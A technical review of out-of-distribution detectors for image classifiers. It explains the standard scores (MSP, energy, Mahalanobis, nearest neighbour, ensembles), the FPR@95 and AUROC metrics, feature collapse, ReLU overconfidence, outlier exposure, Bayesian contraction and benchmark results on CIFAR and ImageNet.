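# Limits of out-of-distribution detectors: missed novelty and confident errors on familiar inputs

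## What an out-of-distribution detector measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a rule that scores each input to a machine-learning model and flags the input as unlike the model's training data when the score passes a threshold. Engineers add one because most models produce an answer for every input. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of the ten even to an eleventh kind of object or a screen of static. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a diagnostic system given a case of a disease absent from its training data, and a self-driving car that should hand control to a person in a situation outside its training. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, or familiar for short.

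*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing, in 1994, to fit a probability model to the data and reject inputs of low likelihood. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2016, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). That year, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the field an easy way to run experiments by training a classifier on one public dataset and then showing it images from another. Their score was the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the whole enterprise but still ranks this score among the best available.

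### Kinds of difference

A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a cartoon cat. A semantic shift introduces a class absent from training. If the same classifier receives an aeroplane, none of its possible answers is correct. Li and colleagues count both shifts as OOD, while Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, reserve the term for semantic shift. A detector that flags the cartoon cat is therefore correct under the first definition but raises a false alarm under the second.

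Researchers grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a wolf is near-OOD and an aeroplane is far-OOD.

These terms come from work on image classifiers, and they fit a changed environment less well. Structural novelty is a change in the rules, the dynamics or the kinds of things in an environment. For a robot that has learned to push boxes, a box heavier than any in its training is an unusual value of a familiar quantity, but boxes that stick to each other on contact follow a new rule. Any single camera frame may look ordinary after such a change, and in that case a detector that scores frames one at a time cannot detect the change.

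### From sensor to alarm

A detector sits at the end of a chain. A sensor turns some part of the world into numbers, the input $x$. An encoder, usually all but the last layer of a neural network, turns $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $z = e(x)$, the features. The last layer turns the features into logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one raw score for each of $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Somewhere along this chain the detector reads off a single number $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. In the convention of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, a high score means familiar:

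$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } S(x) < \lambda.$$

Nobody has a sample of the unknown inputs in advance, so the threshold has to come from familiar data alone. Sun and colleagues describe the usual choice, a threshold that lets through about 95% of in-distribution inputs. For a score that measures distance, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by computing the distance for each of $n$ reference examples, sorting the distances in ascending order, and taking the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable rate of false alarms. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th distance. This lets the engineer choose the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up and how they score.

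### The standard scores

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p(y=k \mid x), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Using a classifier's top softmax probability to detect OOD inputs relies on the idea that the classifier should spread its probability over several classes when an input fits none of them. But softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They still found that OOD inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified familiar ones, which is enough for a detector to work.

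**The energy score** works on the logits before softmax has rescaled them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

with $T$ a constant, often 1, and flag inputs whose negative energy $-E(x)$ is low. The negative energy lies close to the largest logit. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar examples, so a low value of $-E(x)$ counts as a sign of strangeness. Softmax throws this information away. Take two inputs with logits (10, 5, 0) and (5, 0, −5). Their softmax probabilities are identical, with a maximum of about 0.993, while their negative energies are about 10.0 and 5.0. Liu and colleagues show a real pair much like this one: a familiar image and a photograph of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

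**Mahalanobis distance** goes one step further back, to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and score an input by its distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

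The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance by the data's spread in each direction. If the features within a class typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a displacement of 5 is ordinary in the first direction and extreme in the second. Lee and colleagues interpret the score as the logarithm of a probability density, which assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption on a trained network and rejected it.

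**Nearest-neighbour distance**, their alternative, does without any assumption about shape. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, finds the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$, and scores the input by

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

An input is familiar if at least $k$ training examples lie nearby. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

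**Density scores** come from Bishop's proposal. The score is $S(x) = \log p(x;\theta)$, where $p(x;\theta)$ is a separate generative model trained on the inputs without their labels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain that where the density is low, the classifier probably saw too few examples to decide reliably. But they also found models that assign higher density to images from outside the training distribution than to images from within it.

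**Ensemble disagreement** compares several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting points, average their predictions into $p_E$, and define disagreement as

$$D(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_E(y \mid x)\big).$$

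The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. In an ensemble, a high divergence between the networks' predictions suggests that an input is unfamiliar, because training pushes the networks toward the same answers on familiar inputs and constrains them less on others. But the networks can still agree on unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained only on digits, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

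### Two sorts of uncertainty

Disagreement among networks has a more exact meaning. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves, such as a scrawl that half of all readers take for a 4 and half for a 9, and more data do not reduce it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give the standard decomposition, in which $\omega$ stands for the parameters of a model and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data:

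$$\underbrace{H[Y \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I[Y;\omega \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H[Y \mid x, \omega]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. Suppose two networks classify the same picture. If both give cat and dog 50% each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives cat 99% and the other gives dog 99%, the average prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 bits of it are epistemic. The disagreement score $D(x)$ divided by the number of networks equals this epistemic term.

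An OOD detector should measure epistemic uncertainty, but a single softmax output doesn't separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this by adding deliberately ambiguous digits to a set of handwritten ones and using pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. Softmax entropy distinguished clean digits from ambiguous ones, but it could take any value on clothing, so no threshold would have isolated the clothing.

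### Counting hits and misses

The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. FPR@95, a false positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and a score unrelated to whether an input is OOD gives 95%. The name can mislead newcomers because "positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a missed OOD input, not a false alarm.

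In a hypothetical example, a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and its FPR@95 is 60%, so it catches 40 of the OOD inputs and misses 60. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 535 alarms in total, about one in thirteen is genuine. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would produce 4 genuine alarms and about 500 false ones, with the same AUROC and FPR@95. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of this weakness in AUROC and also reported a second measure that is sensitive to how common each type of input is.

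An FPR@95 of 60% is realistic. Sun and colleagues tested several scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier, using five other image collections as the OOD inputs. The table gives the averages over all five collections and the results for two of them, SVHN (house numbers) and Places365 (scenes). All figures are percentages.

| Score | Average FPR@95 | Average AUROC | FPR@95, SVHN | FPR@95, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
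| MSP | 57.67 | 90.86 | 59.66 | 62.46 |
| Energy | 38.02 | 93.05 | 54.41 | 42.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.94 | 86.50 | 9.24 | 83.50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 29.15 | 94.55 | 27.97 | 47.84 |

The MSP detector has an AUROC of 0.91, but at the usual threshold it accepts more than half of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Energy and Mahalanobis distance have nearly the same average FPR@95, yet their AUROCs differ by more than six points. Mahalanobis distance misses 9% of the house numbers and 84% of the scenes, so its average is a poor guide to its performance on either. The nearest-neighbour score performs best, but its inventors ran the comparison, so one should discount its lead a little. The dependence on the kind of OOD input is harder to discount because every detector shows some of it.

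### Differences that never reach the score

MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance all start from the encoder's output. Each has the form $S(x) = g(e(x))$ for some function $g$. If two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the same features, then

$$e(x_1) = e(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; S(x_1) = g(e(x_1)) = g(e(x_2)) = S(x_2),$$

whatever $g$ may be. No cleverer formula and no better threshold can separate them. The same holds one step earlier: a red lamp and a green lamp of equal brightness are one and the same input to a black-and-white camera. A representable difference is one that survives both the sensor and the encoder, and only such a difference can affect the score. Survival is necessary, though hardly sufficient, since a score may give the surviving difference too little weight or count it in the wrong direction.

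OOD inputs rarely have exactly the same features as familiar inputs, but a detector can miss them if their features fall in the region that familiar inputs occupy. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse, and they address it by constraining the encoder during training so that inputs that are far apart stay apart in feature space. The constraint helped in their experiments, but it relies on a measure of distance between raw inputs, which may have little to do with meaning, and it cannot recover information that the sensor never recorded.

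Why should an encoder discard anything useful? Because a classifier's training rewards it only for telling the known classes apart. Yang and colleagues offer the case of a network that learns to tell diseases apart on X-rays. That an image is an X-ray at all is just what a detector would need to know, and it is worthless for the diagnosis, since every training image is one. They prove that under idealized compression the network keeps none of this information. The proof assumes that training minimizes

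$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where the first term charges the features for everything they retain about the input and the second rewards them for what they reveal about the label $y$. Features that mark the domain (X-ray, satellite photograph) add to the charge and earn no reward, so the optimum drops them.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not compress so thoroughly. In their most striking result, models trained on medical images have an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which no person would confuse with a medical scan. A total loss of domain information would have produced 95%. The result is therefore evidence of a partial collapse, which is bad enough to make the detector unreliable but well short of the theorem's limit.

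Changing the encoder changes which inputs the detector misses. Yang and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour detector on features from a network trained on a broad range of images but never on the narrow domain being tested. It accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images showing an unknown class within the domain. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail with an encoder that learns without labels if its learning objective is statistically independent of the labels that define the familiar set. An encoder well matched to the task, however, can improve detection a great deal. When Sun and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with an objective that draws images of the same class together in feature space, the average FPR@95 of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 29.15% to 11.07%, with no change to the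 scoring rule.

This argument applies only partly to ensembles and to density models that work on raw pixels. A density model bypasses the classifier's encoder, so the sensor is the first place where information can be lost. In an ensemble, a difference between inputs can affect the score if any member network preserves it, but members trained on the same task and data are likely to discard the same information.

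### Familiar inputs and right answers

Users of a model mostly want to know whether its answer is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate problem from whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Lu and colleagues also separate the two, calling them misclassification detection and OOD detection. An input can be in or out of distribution, and the model's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

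| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary success; an alarm here is a false alarm | An error that an OOD detector has no reason to flag |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Successful generalization, such as a cartoon cat labelled "cat" | The case for which engineers install the detector |

A detector measures only whether an input is familiar, not whether the model's answer is correct. Under a pure semantic shift, no available label is correct for an unfamiliar input, so every alarm on such an input flags a wrong answer. Under covariate shift, the model may still answer correctly on many unfamiliar inputs, and a detector that works as designed will then reject those correct answers.

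The upper right cell covers calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated classifier is correct on nine in ten of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that guesses between two equally common classes and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. A calibrated model can also make confident errors, meaning wrong outputs to which it assigns high probability. Among 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, it gets about ten wrong. Calibration on familiar data also does not guarantee calibration on unfamiliar data.

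Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is somewhat lower both for misclassified inputs and for OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. A low MSP therefore doesn't show whether an input is OOD or misclassified, and either problem can still occur when MSP is high. Their digit classifier got 169 of 10,000 test digits wrong (1.69%) and gave those wrong answers an average probability of 86%. All 169 digits were in-distribution, so a perfect OOD detector would not have flagged any of them.

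## Image classifiers shown a class they were never taught

An image classifier assigns every possible image to one of its known classes. The region it labels "truck" extends beyond photographs of trucks, so its confidence about an image of an unknown class depends on how its logits happen to extrapolate beyond the training data.

### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that as an input moves far from the training data in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. ReLU networks are the most common type, and they apply the rectified linear unit, the function $\max(0,t)$, to values they compute internally.

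The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU either passes a number through unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no unit switches from one state to the other, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are an affine function of the input, $f(z) = Vz + a$. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many combinations of states. Each combination holds on a convex region with flat sides, and together these regions fill the input space. A straight ray from the origin cannot leave a convex region and return to it later, so the ray crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one for good. Let $x$ be the direction of the ray and $\alpha$ the distance travelled. In the last region the probability of class $k$ is

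$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\,\alpha \langle v_l - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}},$$

where $v_l$ is the $l$-th row of $V$. If $k$ is the class whose logit grows fastest along the ray, every $\langle v_l - v_k, x\rangle$ is negative, every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and $p_k$ tends to 1. The argument breaks down only in directions where two classes tie for the fastest growth, which are vanishingly rare, and in regions where two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine in a normally trained network.

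Suppose a classifier has one input number $x$ and two classes with logits $2x$ and $-x$, and all its training examples lie between $-1$ and $1$. The gap between the logits is $3x$, so the first class has probability $1/(1+e^{-3x})$. This probability is 0.953 at $x=1$, the edge of the training data, and 0.9999 at $x=3$, far outside it. A detector based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) therefore ranks $x=3$ as more familiar than any training example. The energy score does too, because the negative energy rises from 2.05 at $x=1$ to 6.00 at $x=3$. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature $T$, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only shifts the effect to larger $x$, because $3x/T$ still grows without limit.

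The theorem concerns confidence, so it does not necessarily apply to a detector that measures distance. In the example, $x=3$ is two units from the nearest training example. But the nearest-neighbour score, in the form described earlier, first rescales every feature vector to length 1. If $x$ is the only feature, both 1 and 3 become 1, and the distance between them becomes zero.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, $f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$. Far from all the examples every bump is close to zero, the logits are nearly equal, and each of $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. They prove that every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

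$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.2 is enough. Overconfidence at a distance is thus a property of the architecture and no necessary feature of classification.

Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how much scaling is needed in practice, they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise to the permitted range of pixel values. For each of the four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more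 than 95% confidence, so the mechanism behind the theorem also operates within that range.

Training can also reduce a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized confidence on them, and on the nearby images where an optimizer found the highest confidence. With the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier as the score, the FPR@95 fell from 82% to zero on noise images and from 78% to 12% on house numbers, which look quite unlike CIFAR-10's images. It barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%, on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small pictures in a hundred other classes.

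### A new class among the familiar ones

Li and colleagues built a small example of that second problem. They trained a ResNet-18, a modest-sized convolutional network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy on them. When they then showed it pictures of dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Fur, four legs and a snout are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training did not reward the network for learning features that separate cats from dogs.

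A classifier's confidence can fail in the same way when the new class less obviously resembles a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained an even smaller network to tell cars from trucks and found that it classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence had nearly the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

They find that features fail in two ways, and overlap of this kind is the first. In the second, some features do differ for the new class, but the score also includes many irrelevant features, whose variation hides the difference. As a rough example, suppose that a network has 512 features, as a ResNet-18 does, that familiar inputs form a Gaussian cloud, and that members of a new class differ from it by 5 standard deviations in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input averages 512, with a standard deviation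 of 32. The new class adds 25 to the average, less than one standard deviation, so the detector accepts most of its members as familiar. With only 10 features, including the one that matters, the average would be 10 and the standard deviation 4.5, and an extra 25 would be easy to detect.

To find out how much error each failure causes, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar features from OOD features with labelled examples of both. No real detector has such examples. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance on a selected set of feature directions, choosing the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that best exposed the OOD data in question. Writing $A$ for AUROC, one can then split the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis score into three parts:

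$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

If the ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.80, the selected score 0.90 and the oracle 0.92, indistinguishable features would account for 0.08 of the total error of 0.20, irrelevant features for 0.10 and everything else for 0.02.

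They applied this to four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two were convolutional networks and two were vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The OOD inputs came from Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species) and ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 other classes, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled for the paper *ImageNet-OOD*. Selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

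An engineer cannot pick the right directions in advance, because they depend on the OOD data. The 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. Two refinements of Mahalanobis distance are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but they brought little or no improvement on transformers.

Li and colleagues call the first part of the error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is somewhat too strong, because their oracle can only draw a flat boundary, while a nearest-neighbour score can follow a curved one and might in principle separate features that the oracle cannot. The figure is better read as an estimate, and a fairly generous one because the oracle had access to the correct answers.

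### Uncertain about the label

The overlap also affects scores based on logits, which have a further problem. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known label applies, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and show that each can occur without the other.

Familiar images can have high label uncertainty. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen. All four are ImageNet classes, so a classifier that spreads its probability over them has made no mistake. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify images with several valid labels. Classifiers were markedly less confident on these than on other familiar images, and the logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

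OOD images can also have low label uncertainty. For the "striped" class of Textures, no logit-based score did better than chance, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and the three OOD collections, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for energy, entropy and the largest logit also exceeded 60%. With MSP, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar. The strongest network in the comparison, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was trained without labels on a large collection of internet images. It accepted 56% with MSP and 45% with the largest logit.

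### The remedies

Combining features and logits should help if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested the sum of a normalized Mahalanobis score and a normalized MSP score, as well as ViM, an established hybrid. Both combinations did well on Textures. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, neither consistently beat the better of its components, as one would expect where the features overlap, since neither component then provides useful information.

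**Outlier exposure**, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. It is the method Hein and colleagues used with noise, applied to real images from outside the known classes. The network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is the collection of outliers, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The first term rewards correct labels on familiar images and the second rewards indecision on the outliers. Li and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it improved the detection of new classes on most of their test collections. It didn't help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training.

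The method also lowered accuracy on images of the known classes under a covariate shift, such as CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise or blur, by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. This happens because the second term of the loss trains the network to give uncertain predictions on a broad range of unusual images, which includes unusual images of cats. Whether the drop is acceptable depends on the application. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that can classify the new images to one that flags them all.

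One can also give the network an extra class for everything unknown. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, but it could not reliably place hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. The classifier had learned what cups and skyscrapers have in common rather than the concept of being neither a keyboard nor a porcupine.

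**Bayesian methods and ensembles** are the remedy with the best theoretical credentials, because they estimate epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ of the model, the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

Each training example adds a factor to the product, and parameters that predict the example badly lose weight. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the posterior contracts around the parameters that fit best. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input, even though classes missing from the training data, such as dogs, still exist. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot measure whether an input belongs to an unknown class.

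The earlier one-dimensional classifier, whose logit gap was $3x$, illustrates the effect. Suppose its slope is uncertain, with a Gaussian posterior of mean 3 and standard deviation $s$. Far out on the positive side, each candidate slope gives a confident answer, the first class if the slope is positive and the second if it is negative, so the averaged confidence in the first class tends to the posterior probability of a positive slope. With $s=3$ that is 84%, well below the near-certainty of a single network, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.63 bits. Bayesian averaging therefore corrects the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem describes, but the correction fades with more data because $s$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Four times as many examples give $s=1.5$, a confidence of 97.7% and 0.16 bits. Nine times as many give $s=1$,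 99.9% and 0.015 bits. The new examples all lie between $-1$ and $1$, so they determine the slope more precisely but provide no other information about distant inputs.

Li and colleagues observed this with real photographs. They took fixed features from an ImageNet network, trained only a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the posterior over that layer's parameters. As they added familiar images, OOD detection got worse and approached the level of a single network with no Bayesian treatment. (Data that a model has generated itself can contract a posterior just as well, a matter that returns with language models.)

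The experiment shows that the effect is real, though its set-up favours the effect. A final layer on fixed features has few parameters, so the data soon determine most of them. In a full network, many parameters may have no influence on any familiar image. If a feature is zero for every training image, its weight keeps its prior distribution however large $n$ becomes, and an input that activates the feature will still produce disagreement. Contraction removes disagreement in directions that the training data cover. Whether it does so for a particular new class depends on whether that class activates a feature that the familiar classes do not.

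Scale is the remaining candidate. Larger networks with more varied training data learn more features, and some of these may separate classes the network was not trained to separate. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks and found that detection improved with size. Even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, however, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best of six practical scores performed clearly worse than the oracle. They take this as proof that scale does not fix the method. But an oracle AUROC somewhere near 0.95 could also mean that the features contain most of the information needed to recognize the unknown classes, and that the scores fail to use it.

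### Gains from pretraining

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) found that large-scale pretraining improved detection on a pair of datasets that had resisted progress, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown. The best earlier AUROC was about 85%. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (some 21,000 classes), trained it further on CIFAR-100, and reached 96% with the plain Mahalanobis score. Even MSP reached 92%. Fort and colleagues also sorted a sample of the images themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

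How well pretraining worked depended on the network's architecture, its size and whether the pretraining used labels. A small convolutional network pretrained on the same images got only 82%, and a much larger one got 90%. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 89%, compared with 93% for one pretrained with labels. Fort and colleagues had stopped training the second transformer early so that both were equally accurate on CIFAR-100.

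A follow-up experiment added a few labelled outliers. With one image from each of the ten unknown classes, the AUROC was 98.7%, and with ten images from each it was 99.46%. This is an impressive way to detect outlier classes identified in advance, and it needs few labelled images. But it is little evidence that the method detects classes nobody has anticipated, because the test images came from the same classes as the labelled outliers.

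A milder version of the same reservation applies to the 96%. CIFAR-10's classes were not among the classifier's possible answers, but the encoder had already learned to tell them apart, because ImageNet-21k includes dogs, ships and trucks. Li and colleagues found a clear sign of this when they plotted the detection performance of 54 networks against their accuracy. The two rose together up to an accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet. Above that, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were noticeably better than others of nearly equal accuracy at detecting ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k. Broad pretraining helps partly because it leaves fewer classes that are new to the encoder. That is a good solution for many purposes, since a deployed classifier will be shown dogs far more often than objects that appear in no photograph on the internet.

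Recent results on ImageNet-1K show the same division between easy and hard cases. The table gives FPR@95 in percent from two papers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a score, VNS, and tests it on a small transformer. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) includes results for GEN, a score computed from the logits, on an ImageNet-1K classifier. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD, and the other three collections are far-OOD.

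| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (*Vendi Novelty Scores*) | 80.9 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| VNS (*Vendi Novelty Scores*) | 70.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 42.9 | 25.7 |
| MSP (*Dataset Identity*) | 74.5 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| GEN (*Dataset Identity*) | 68.6 | 49.1 | 11.7 | 39.7 | 24.5 |

Both newer scores miss fewer than half as many unknown images as the 2016 baseline on iNaturalist, but they still miss more than two thirds of the unknown images on SSB-hard.

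### New classes and new styles

Some of the progress on the easier collections may have little to do with recognizing new classes. OpenImage-O and iNaturalist come from different sources than ImageNet and were collected differently, so their images can also differ in framing, resolution or style. A detector that reacts to style will flag these images and appear to recognize new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to separate the effect of new classes from the effect of style. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K, so that the style would stay nearly constant while the classes changed.

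An earlier benchmark had used "pastry dough" as an unknown class although ImageNet-1K contains "dough". To avoid such overlap, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed every class above or below a known class in the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet. They removed all living things because the hierarchy is unreliable for them (it does not include "cattle" under "herbivore"). They also removed pairs that people can't tell apart in a photograph, such as viola and violin. This last step took 20 hours of looking at pictures, and a final check took another six.

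They then compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows AUROC in percent for seven of the scores. ViM is the hybrid mentioned above, and ASH-B alters the features before computing the logits. In the third column, the familiar images are paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes from ImageNet-R, and the unknown images are photographs from ImageNet-OOD. The fourth column measures how well a score separates correctly classified ImageNet images from everything the classifier gets wrong, whether because the class is unknown or because it misclassified a known one.

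| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | Wrong answers, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |
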